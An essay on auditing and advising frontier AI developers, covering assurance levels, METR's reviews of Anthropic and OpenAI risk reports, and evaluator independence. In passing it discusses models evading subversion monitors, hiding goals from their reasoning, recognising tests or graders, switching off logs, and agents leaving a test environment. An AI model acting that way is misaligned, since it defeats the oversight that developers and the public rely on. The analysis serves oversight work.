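Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing. He and his co-authors want a much wider examination. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both depend on "deep, secure access to non-public information".

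The second part matters because it covers things the developer never claimed. Auditors would compare the company's conduct with its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. They would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would also examine how the company makes decisions, since a model that looks safe can still be dangerous if staff have the wrong permissions or managers overrule the safety team.

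Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much an audit depends on trusting the company. At Level 1, which they consider the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly assess a particular system. They recommend this level as a baseline for all frontier AI. Level 2 requires more private information, less reliance on the company's statements and a fuller assessment of risks across the organisation. They want the leading developers to reach it soon. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible. At Level 4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

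Apollo's pilot would be hard to place on this scale. It includes unreleased models and training records, which suggests Level 2, but it covers one subject, not the whole company. Readers who see a single number may therefore miss a difference in scope that they care about, unless the report states the scope as prominently as the level.

The proposal would also let auditors choose their own measures and widen an audit's scope in response to what they found. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Each finding would state the conditions under which it held and would lapse automatically when those conditions changed, because a new model or permission can make a sound opinion misleading within days. A body modelled on the PCAOB would set standards for auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

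The paper's many authors include people from METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would probably gain work if developers adopted its proposals. Its claims about demand for audits therefore deserve close scrutiny, but the levels are useful whoever does the auditing.

### What the developers' own association accepts

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, supports outside assessment but describes a looser arrangement. It lists three functions for outside assessment: "confirmation" of the developer's own tests, "robustness" work that uses independent methods or attacks the safeguards, and "supplementation" of the internal team's skills or capacity. These closely match the jobs that OpenAI lists for outsiders.

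Confirmation is closest to audit. An assessor might repeat a test whose result was near a danger threshold, or ask whether a quiz about germs measures the ability to build a biological weapon. In what the Forum calls a holistic review, the assessor follows the whole argument from test results to the decision that a model is safe enough. Supplementation is much more like advice.

The Forum agrees with Brundage and colleagues that outsiders should complement internal teams, not replace them, and that the field lacks accepted standards. They disagree about who decides what access outsiders get. The Forum says developers may bring in assessors "where appropriate", at the times and depths likely to produce useful results, and should give them only the minimum information necessary. Under the auditing proposal, the evidence auditors need for their opinion would determine their access. A company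 that follows the Forum's advice could have excellent outside testing and still never face an audit, and the Forum says its report doesn't cover broader auditing.

### Following one claim to an opinion

The third claim in Apollo's pilot is that models "have not attempted subversion during internal use". An auditor checking this claim would have to settle several things before looking at any records.

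An auditor checking a developer's claim about whether its models have tried to weaken controls would need to know which models and dates the claim covers. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that the pilot is limited to models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. The auditor would also need a written rule for what counts as an attempt, since the claim could be false under one definition but not under another. An agent that switches off a log because it is slowing down its work has weakened a control, but perhaps without meaning to. The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify, because OpenAI's agents left their test environment, which is a control, but did so during a cybersecurity exercise.

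The evidence would then come from records of agents' actions and, where available, their reasoning. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, the first stage gives Apollo access to OpenAI's monitoring systems, the behaviours those systems flagged, and researchers who can explain the context. Flagged cases are the obvious place to begin, but they can't settle the claim, because the worst case is an attempt that no monitor noticed.

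Apollo could read a random sample of the unflagged records. Suppose there are ten million of them, and staff read 3,000 and find no attempt. If a fraction *p* of all the records contained one, the chance of drawing 3,000 clean records would be about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 0.001. Apollo could therefore say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one record in 1,000 contained an attempt, but that could still mean as many as about 10,000 records with attempts.

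So the auditor would have to rely on automated monitors, and could test them by planting fake attempts at subversion and counting how many they catch. If they catch 80%, a single real attempt has a one in five chance of getting through, while three unrelated attempts would all get through less than 1% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). If the monitors then caught no real attempts, that would be decent evidence against a pattern of subversion, but weak evidence against a single attempt. This reasoning also assumes that real attempts look like planted ones. A model that had learned what triggers the monitors might evade them every time.

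Chen, Rabanser and colleagues describe the same difficulty more generally in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*. Evaluators struggle to inspect the huge volume of records that agents produce, and their tools for doing so are unreliable. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack used AI agents to search for harmful actions and acknowledged that this method had limitations and biases.

The accountants' four opinions would carry over to this claim roughly as follows.

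| Opinion | What the auditor would conclude | When it would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The claim holds for the named models and dates | The records are complete, the monitors catch nearly all planted attempts, and every flagged case has an innocent explanation |
| Qualified | The claim holds, with a stated exception | OpenAI kept no usable records for one small group of agents |
| Adverse | The claim is false | The auditor confirms one attempt |
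| Disclaimer | The auditor can't give an opinion | Large parts of the record are missing, or the monitors miss too many planted attempts |

The claim is much easier to disprove than to confirm, because a single attempt would disprove it. An auditor probably can't yet give an unqualified opinion with reasonable assurance. A more realistic good result would be limited assurance, meaning that Apollo looked in specified places, with monitors of measured quality, and found nothing.

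The disclaimer is also a serious possibility. Infobae reports that OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, although it agreed not to hide data just because they were unfavourable. If the missing records were important enough, the honest response would be for Apollo to refuse to give an opinion, even if everything it had seen looked fine. The terms leave room for this, since Apollo's reports may list the questions it couldn't assess.

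In finance, an auditor's refusal to sign a company's accounts has consequences. In June 2020 the accounting firm EY refused to sign the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, because it couldn't confirm that €1.9 billion in cash existed. Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later. If Apollo issued a disclaimer of opinion, OpenAI could still carry on using the model, because the pilot doesn't make a favourable opinion a condition of use.

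### Is the science ready?

Many researchers doubt that anyone can audit AI safety yet. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative about anything outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems become more complex. If an audit uses poor criteria, its formal finding might be no more than a guess.

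Supporters can reply that many of developers' claims are about ordinary facts. An auditor doesn't need a mature science of alignment to check whether a company ran a test before release, used the settings it reported or fixed a known flaw by a certain date. Financial audits also began before accounting standards were complete. American companies had to publish audited accounts decades before the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which now writes the rules, opened in 1973. The comparison is limited, because accountants already had centuries of experience with bookkeeping, and nobody has comparable experience with scheming models. It seems sensible to audit the factual claims now and to attach much weaker assurance to judgments about a model's hidden tendencies.

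### When a pass misleads

A weak audit could also be worse than none if it made people less careful. When METR's six-person team started at Anthropic, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He expected the team to use most of its capacity keeping up with the documents, and warned that some of the material they didn't read would matter.

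More staff wouldn't fix every version of this problem. Redwood Research has published an argument that current alignment assessments are less reliable than developers claim. Anthropic concluded that its model Mythos Preview probably had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. That conclusion relied on a claim about how reliable its assessment was, and Anthropic was only "moderately confident" in that claim. METR's first Frontier Risk Report relied on similar claims, though with more uncertainty. An outside audit adds little if auditors and developers both trust tests that miss the same thing.

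Mature professions have this problem too. EY approved Wirecard's accounts for about ten years before refusing to do so. Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what an audit establishes and what the public thinks it establishes.

The assurance levels and the lapsing of old opinions are meant to narrow that gap. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter, which would shorten the time an outdated opinion circulates. These measures would help careful readers more than a customer who sees only the word "audited" in an advertisement, so auditors would also need some control over how a company describes the audit opinion.

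### Will employees stop talking?

The nuclear operators in INPO can admit mistakes partly because INPO keeps its reports confidential. An auditor writes for outsiders, and an engineer who knows this may answer only the question asked, or stop writing down doubts. Evaluators would then lose useful help. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees tell evaluators what they are missing.

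Nobody seems to have measured whether audits have this effect at AI developers. Auditors depend less on candour than partners do, because they can check what people tell them against the records. But an auditor facing millions of records needs somebody to suggest where to look. Sarbanes-Oxley partly addresses this problem by requiring audit committees to let employees raise accounting concerns confidentially and anonymously. An AI developer could do the same for safety concerns and give the auditor access to them. This would help employees who already suspect that something is wrong, but it would do less to elicit the casual remarks that start investigations. Engineers are more likely to make those remarks to somebody who isn't writing an audit opinion on the company.

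## The case for an advisory role

Engineers who would be guarded with an auditor might show an adviser a half-finished test and ask what is wrong with it. They risk little by asking, because the adviser won't issue an opinion on the company. The company also benefits, because a test is easier to change before anyone has run it.

Timing is probably the best argument for advice. If an outsider notices during planning that a test is too easy, the developer can replace it within days. If an auditor finds the same flaw after release, the developer may have to repeat months of work and restrict a product that people already use. That gives the developer a reason to insist the flaw doesn't matter. Open-weight models are the extreme case, because a developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded.

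Advisers can also work without agreed standards. Nobody has settled how much risk is "significant", so an auditor would struggle to give a proper opinion on it. A virologist acting as an adviser can still point out that a model could pass a quiz on viruses yet be no help in a laboratory. Advisers can raise suspicions too, such as that some monitoring results look too good, though an auditor couldn't put these in an opinion without evidence.

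### Private and published advice

Some advice stays private. A few METR staff commented as individuals on early drafts of Anthropic's pilot risk report, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Nobody outside the two organisations can tell what they suggested at that stage or whether Anthropic followed their suggestions.

In other cases the adviser or the company publishes an account of the advice, usually too late to affect the decision. METR gave OpenAI its recommendations on gpt-oss before the model's release in August 2025, but didn't publish its account until late October. The private exchange could improve the tests, and other people could later use the published account to judge how OpenAI had treated its advisers.

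### What OpenAI did with METR's recommendations

OpenAI first tested its harmful training on an older model, o4-mini, and showed the outside reviewers a draft paper, a description of the training data and records of that test. It ran the main experiment on gpt-oss later, so it could still change the experiment after the review.

METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and classed six as highly urgent. OpenAI's guidelines had limited what METR could usefully suggest. Each recommendation had to concern catastrophic risk, either improve the tests or add new ones, and be something OpenAI could do within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

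| Kind of recommendation | Made by METR | Implemented by OpenAI, on METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the model to show its full ability | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Protective measures | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

Much of the urgent advice concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests, so its ProtocolQA score might determine whether a model counted as "High" risk. METR asked for checks on the test's reliability. An earlier version had overestimated performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected one. METR also wanted the simulated attacker to train on material more like the test, so OpenAI added procedures containing mistakes that o3 had inserted.

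Another urgent recommendation was to separate refusals from failures. A model that refuses a question gets the same score as one that doesn't know the answer, but an attacker can train the refusals away. OpenAI published results that showed the difference.

OpenAI was less forthcoming about its criteria. METR asked what results would lead it to rate a model "High", and OpenAI replied that it used a holistic process that included test results, threats and safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risk, but it did not share them or its reasons for choosing them. So METR could help OpenAI measure the model better without knowing which results would have changed OpenAI's conclusion.

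In the model card, the technical document that accompanied gpt-oss, OpenAI gave its reasons for declining three recommendations, without naming the reviewers who had made them:

- One was to let the model make several attempts and keep the best, across all the tests. OpenAI had partly done this elsewhere and expected little gain from full reruns.
- Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the risk thresholds because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI thought it gave a safety signal that no other test did, and said that wider changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release.
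- The last was to compare gpt-oss with closed models in a way that accounted for refusals. OpenAI's closed models already answered nearly all the harmless stand-in questions, so it thought the comparison would show little.

These are reasonable replies, and a specialist could argue with each of them. That is more than most advisers get in public.

### Advice on Anthropic's pilot risk report

METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. METR labels several of them "Partnership" on its website, but they were also advice, because METR commented on drafts that Anthropic then rewrote.

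The pilot review began on 20 August 2025. Anthropic gave METR the full report, a version with the planned redactions, an internal team's criticism of the report, and sample data from its alignment tests. Staff from both organisations used a shared Slack channel. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, such as that the company had not trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. It asked Anthropic to let employees see the answers, and sought interviews with employees who hadn't seen them. By publication it had interviewed only one, whose account was broadly consistent with the checklist, which is useful but limited evidence.

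One question on the checklist led Anthropic to correct parts of the report. Reading a model's written reasoning is a good way to catch bad intentions only if training hasn't taught the model to leave them out. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

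Assembling material for an outsider can help in the same way. In August 2026, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic noticed that its search for break-ins by its models had missed some transcripts. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then widened the search from about 141,000 transcripts to about 481 million and found nothing else as serious. An auditor's request might have had the same result, so this is an argument for outside questions in general more than for advice.

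METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in the pilot, that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, but disagreed with part of the argument. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that hiding a bad goal might not be complex, since a model could learn through training never to write the goal down. The model might also learn to recognise a test without reasoning about it in words. METR thought this unlikely in Opus 4, partly because the model's abilities were limited, but it found Anthropic overconfident.

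An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three and nine. Some of the issues in the final version were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more than 11 of the original 23. But as Anthropic accepts more of METR's advice, METR is increasingly judging a document it helped to write, which American law is meant to stop financial auditors from doing.

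### The reviews of 2026

METR partly solved this problem by keeping a record of both versions. In March, METR (2026) published separate reviews of the 11 February version of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and of a revision that Anthropic had sent it on 3 March. Each review had an appendix on how the two reviews differed. A reader who saw only the second review would not know what Anthropic had originally claimed.

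METR did the same in May for a chapter of Anthropic's February risk report, in which the company argued that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research and development. METR (2026) told readers to rely on its original review, because that review covered the report as METR first received it. METR's verdict was much harsher than in the pilot. In its updated review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. This is a criticism of the argument, and the risk could still have been very low.

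The October review was lighter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. They made small changes after Anthropic commented, but none to their conclusions. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR had questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

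METR had far more information for the November review, including the private version of the August report, internal data and interviews with staff. The main question was whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold the company had set. Rodriguez describes this threshold in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* as the point at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By the time its models reach that point, Anthropic plans to have made them harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

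Anthropic had said in August that it didn't believe its models had reached this point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold. METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed roughly 80% of the speedup to Anthropic's use of its own AI, though Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure.

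METR's Ajeya Cotra went further than the review, writing that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Sam McCandlish of Anthropic replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised an Anthropic analysis within weeks that would cover where the company stood against its own policy, along with new safety and security measures.

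The dates weaken the argument from timing. METR made its doubt about the July models public nearly four months after 15 July. Anthropic probably heard of it earlier, since it reviewed the text before publication, but any extra precautions would have been most useful in July. In the pilot, too, Anthropic had already released both models when the formal review began. METR's advice improved Anthropic's account of its risks, but the reviews give little evidence that the advice changed a decision about a model. The advice on gpt-oss at least changed the tests before the release.

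### Goodfire and SecureBio

Goodfire's work at OpenAI could show the advantage of good timing more clearly. Goodfire's researchers will use their own software to look inside OpenAI's models during training runs. If they found that a half-trained model had learned to recognise the program that grades it, OpenAI's engineers could correct the reward and continue from an earlier checkpoint. Evaluators who published a report months later could only explain what went wrong.

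OpenAI's researchers decide what to do with the findings, but Goodfire will also publish what it learns as the collaboration progresses, according to Mowshowitz. Goodfire could do this without saying whether a particular model was safe, and readers shouldn't expect it to make that judgment.

SecureBio has a narrower job at Anthropic, reviewing one chapter of the August report. Even without access to training records, a biosecurity specialist can say a lot about whether a chapter on chemical and biological weapons describes realistic dangers. NDTV reports that Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the review. A small advisory job may therefore let both sides find out whether a larger one would work.

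### When a company ignores its advisers

None of these advisers can make a developer do anything. If the advice is private, the developer can ignore it without anyone else knowing, and an adviser who has signed a confidentiality agreement may be unable to complain.

Rejecting advice has more serious consequences when the advice is public, as a dispute over an Alzheimer's drug shows. In November 2020 a panel of outside experts advised the US Food and Drug Administration on aducanumab. Ten of the eleven voted that the main trial was not good enough evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. The agency approved the drug in June 2021 anyway. But the vote was public, so doctors and insurers knew how weak the experts thought the evidence was. Three panel members resigned, Medicare largely limited coverage to patients in clinical trials, and in 2024 the manufacturer announced that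 it would stop selling the drug.

AI developers have no equivalent of Medicare, which can refuse to pay after reading the advice. A large customer could refuse to pay, but only if it knew what the advisers had recommended.

### Borrowed credibility

Advice can mislead people even when the company follows most of it. The statement "Outside experts reviewed our safety tests" was true of gpt-oss, but many readers would take it to mean that the experts approved of the release, and nobody had asked METR whether it approved.

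SecureBio's earlier work for OpenAI had a similar problem. SecureBio tested a version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had trained toward harmful uses, and found that it generally did better on biological tasks than DeepSeek R1, the most capable open-weight model available for comparison, but worse than o3. OpenAI then ran its own comparisons and concluded that two newer open-weight models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, had caught up with it. The second result is more reassuring because it implies that releasing gpt-oss would give attackers little they couldn't already get. The model card attributes both findings correctly, but it puts them side by side under a heading about external experts, so a hurried reader could easily credit SecureBio with both.

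METR's staff have tried to discourage such readings. Lucas Sato wrote that it was reasonable for OpenAI to review METR's GPT-5 evaluation before publication because METR hadn't intended it as "a robust formal oversight artifact". Few people who come across METR's name in a product announcement will know this. The adviser could write one sentence on what it was not asked to judge, and the company could print it wherever it mentions the review.

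### Adopt or explain

Companies could also commit to answering each recommendation publicly, either by adopting it or by explaining why they won't. American transport has a similar rule. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't order changes. When it makes a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, federal law requires the Secretary to reply in writing within 90 days, saying whether the department will adopt it in full, in part or not at all, and giving reasons for any refusal. The Board publishes the replies and records whether it finds them acceptable.

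OpenAI's appendix on gpt-oss is the closest example in AI of such a reply. It has 13 entries for all the reviewers together, although METR alone made 17 recommendations. Some entries may combine several recommendations, and OpenAI did give METR its reasons for the others, but the public can't match each recommendation to an answer. A firmer rule would need to require a numbered list to make this possible.

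The adviser should also be able to say whether the developer's response is good enough. OpenAI said it had clarified its risk criteria, but METR considered that recommendation only partly addressed. This probably explains why OpenAI counted nine of METR's recommendations as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. The difference is small, but it concerns what OpenAI would count as dangerous, and readers know about it only because METR published its own account.

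If companies must reply publicly to every suggestion, engineers may become as guarded as they would be with an auditor, and advisers may stop making suggestions that could look foolish. It would make sense to require public replies only to a final list of formal recommendations and keep earlier conversations private. Companies could still give vague reasons in their replies, and some details of biology or security would have to stay secret.

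The rule would also not cover any question the company excluded from the start. In its guidelines for the gpt-oss review, OpenAI did not invite advice on whether to release the model, so replying to every recommendation would still have left that question out. The company should therefore publish its instructions to advisers along with its reply.

Somebody with power over the company also has to read the reply. At Anthropic this could be the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. The Trust can request an outside review of a risk report, but it had not done so for the August report when Mowshowitz discussed that report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He thought the Trust should at least request one next time.

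## Whether an evaluator chosen by the company can be independent

Anthropic chose METR to examine it, and OpenAI chose its four assessors. Reuters reports that experts worry about the evaluators' independence for this reason. METR's best-known safeguard is that it takes no money from AI companies, but an evaluator can also depend on a developer for access, other business or its staff's next jobs.

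### How dependence can bend a finding

An evaluator paid by the developer may describe a borderline result favorably, or skip an expensive test that could only bring bad news. A flat fee agreed in advance gives the evaluator less reason to soften a finding than a bonus for finishing before a launch.

A developer's choice of evaluators can bias findings even if it doesn't pay them. The developer decides whom to invite and whether to invite them again. An evaluator without access to unreleased models has little to publish or show its donors, so evaluators have a reason to go easy on the developer. A company can also pick evaluators who already share its view of which risks matter. Their reports would be sincere but still biased by the company's choice of who wrote them.

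An evaluator that does other work for a developer can lose that work as well as the evaluation fee, as Arthur Andersen could at Enron. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites some evidence from credit ratings, a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies. Investors paid one agency, and the rated companies paid the other. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Owning shares in the developer is a more direct problem, because the evaluator loses money if a bad report lowers their value.

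The effect of career ties on independence is harder to judge. Few people can assess a frontier model, and many of them learned how at a developer. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, had worked at OpenAI. Research on other industries is mixed. Jess Cornaggia and colleagues found in 2016 that credit analysts tended to inflate the ratings of companies that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who left for private law firms had, on average, pursued their cases more aggressively. Perhaps the lawyers were showing their skill to law firms in general, while the analysts were trying to please one employer. If so, an evaluator who hopes for a job at the company they are examining is a bigger worry than one who used to work there.

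### A trial with 473 factories

The strongest evidence that being chosen and paid by the company changes what auditors report comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required many of its dirtier factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. As formal safeguards, the state recertified audit teams every two years, barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could revoke the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports.

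Regulators, auditors and factories all told Duflo and colleagues that the system produced unreliable information. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were probably inventing some of their readings.

The researchers worked with the state regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits:

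- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These "backchecks" usually took place within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the backchecks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

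Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just inside the limit, where they would look less suspicious than very low ones. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to file such a report. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how much readings usually vary), and most of the reductions came from the dirtiest plants.

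Some audit firms, including 15 in 2010, worked under both sets of rules at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that they were still more truthful under the new rules, which gave auditors less to lose by being honest. The improvement therefore didn't come simply from the new system attracting more honest auditors.

Because every plant in the new system received all the changes together, the researchers couldn't measure how much each one contributed. They have weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped. They also argue that the changes depend on each other, since auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency if plants can choose them, even with backchecks, and a plant can bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody repeats the readings.

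### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat result most useful for AI is that what the same firms reported depended heavily on the terms of their work. Arguments about evaluators often focus on whether particular people are honest, but it makes sense to examine the terms on which METR or Accenture works first.

Much of the rest applies poorly to AI. Gujarat had a numerical limit for each pollutant, and a second team could put the same instrument in the same chimney ten days later. For some AI tests, a second evaluator could do something similar by rerunning a sample of tests on the same checkpoint, or rereading a sample of the transcripts the first had cleared. But if two teams disagree about whether the risk of sabotage is "very low", this doesn't show that either was dishonest.

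Gujarat also had forty-two audit firms taking part in the first year, any of which could do the job, whereas Apollo's specialists in scheming and SecureBio's biologists can't easily do each other's work. The factories probably cut pollution because they expected accurate reports to reach a regulator that could close a plant or have its water and electricity cut off. More honest reports about an AI developer might not change its behaviour if nobody has comparable power over it.

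METR and Apollo publish under their own names and would be embarrassed if they missed a serious danger. This probably makes them more careful than Gujarat's auditors, who filed forms that the regulator barely read, though Andersen's famous name did not prevent its audit failures.

### Who pays METR

METR did not accept payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to CNBC (2026). It also tested Claude Opus 5.5 without pay, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Donations allow METR to work unpaid. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months for work that includes risk assessments and incident investigations, compared with $13.6 million in contributions for all of 2024. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff and could still pay them if it lost the goodwill of any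 developer.

Critics have pointed to less direct ties between evaluators and developers. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its connections to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. One often-mentioned connection is through the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which recommended about $1.5 million in grants to ARC in 2022, when METR's team was still part of ARC. Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic.

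METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. This is a good rule, but it doesn't fully answer the critics, because it still allows donations from Anthropic investors who aren't executives. METR could address this by publishing its large donors' holdings in AI developers.

METR's published work is some evidence against the suspicion. In May 2026 METR wrote that Anthropic had not adequately supported one of its main conclusions about risk, and five months later Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access. So METR kept its place after at least one harsh review. But this is only one case, and outsiders mostly hear about evaluators that a company kept and may not hear about one it quietly stopped using.

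### Accenture and the Forum's conditions

Accenture, by contrast, receives payment directly from Anthropic for its evaluation work, and in December 2025 the two companies set up a joint business group to sell AI services built on Claude. Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on its models. When the companies announced the evaluation work in September 2026, each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity.

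On the same day, the AI Evaluator Forum published its letter on embedded evaluators. As a minimum, its signatories want evaluation organisations to meet these conditions on independence:

- AI developers don't own or govern them.
- They have no other significant commercial business with developers.
- They accept no payment or other reward that depends on their findings.
- They disclose conflicts of interest and take steps to reduce them.
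- They keep full editorial control over their reports.

AI Evaluator Forum also wants developers to protect evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits, and wants funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

METR appears to meet the conditions on ownership, commercial business and payment. The donations it receives give it some of the financial protection the signatories want, but its access has no similar protection. Accenture does not easily meet the condition on other business, as Tom's Guide points out. A joint group with 30,000 trained staff is significant business in the ordinary sense of the word.

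Under Anthropic's own looser test, which it wrote in October, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could argue that it passes. Even if it received Anthropic's whole billion, that would average $200 million a year, compared with yearly revenue of about $70 billion. But Accenture has built part of its business on customers' trust in Claude, so a damaging report on Claude could hurt its own sales. The Forum's condition covers this problem, which a test of financial dependence can miss.

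Replacing Accenture with another large consultancy might not make the evaluator more independent. Deloitte and PwC also belong to the network of firms that help Anthropic bring Claude to large companies, and Anthropic supports its members with programmes and funding. Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Accenture may therefore be no more independent when evaluating OpenAI than when evaluating Anthropic.

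The Forum's signatories, who include staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio signing in a personal capacity, have interests too. A strict rule on commercial business would keep much larger competitors out of their field. The rule still seems right, and it resembles the Sarbanes-Oxley limits on what auditors may sell to their clients.

### Paid and unpaid work at OpenAI

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it offered compensation to all its outside assessors, that some declined it on principle, and that no payment depended on the results. This payment policy satisfies the Forum's condition on contingent rewards, but readers can't tell who was paid unless each report says so. It would take almost no effort to add a line to every report disclosing fees, free computing credits and other contracts.

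Goodfire's case is unusual because it will help debug OpenAI's training runs, yet one of its investors is OpenAI's main competitor, Anthropic, which took part in its $50 million funding round in April 2025. That investment might make Goodfire less likely to flatter OpenAI, but it also gives OpenAI a reason to worry about its secrets. A startup's owners may also hope that a developer will buy the company one day, which gives the startup a reason to be agreeable now.

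Evaluators who need revenue are more exposed to pressure from developers than METR is. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an evaluator who writes an unfavourable report has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?" Having many clients reduces that fear, since losing one won't put the evaluator out of business. But it also makes developers more cautious about sharing information. According to Clubic, Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR's embedded team partly because evaluators can work for other companies.

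### The comparison with bank examiners

Dario Amodei and his company have both compared embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. A government regulator, such as the Federal Reserve or the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, employs those examiners and decides where to send them.

Banks pay for much of this supervision through compulsory fees. This is less of a threat to independence because a bank can't withhold the fee after a bad report or use it to hire a more lenient supervisor. The system worked worse where banks could choose their supervisor. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched its supervisor from the Comptroller of the Currency to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded by fees from the firms it supervised and had a reputation for leniency. Countrywide nearly collapsed within a year, and in 2010 Congress voted to abolish the office.

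Bank examiners can also order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth or force out its managers, and in extreme cases close it, says Julie Andersen Hill, a banking scholar and dean of law at the University of Wyoming. By contrast, the evaluators Amodei proposes could investigate and report but not stop a model's training or release, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026). Hill thinks evaluators look a lot like an internal compliance department if the company picks them, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions.

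That is a little harsh on METR, which, unlike a compliance department, can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's permission. Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the security company XBOW and has tested unreleased models, agrees that evaluators have no veto, but he told CNBC that they can force a developer to make an informed decision before a release.

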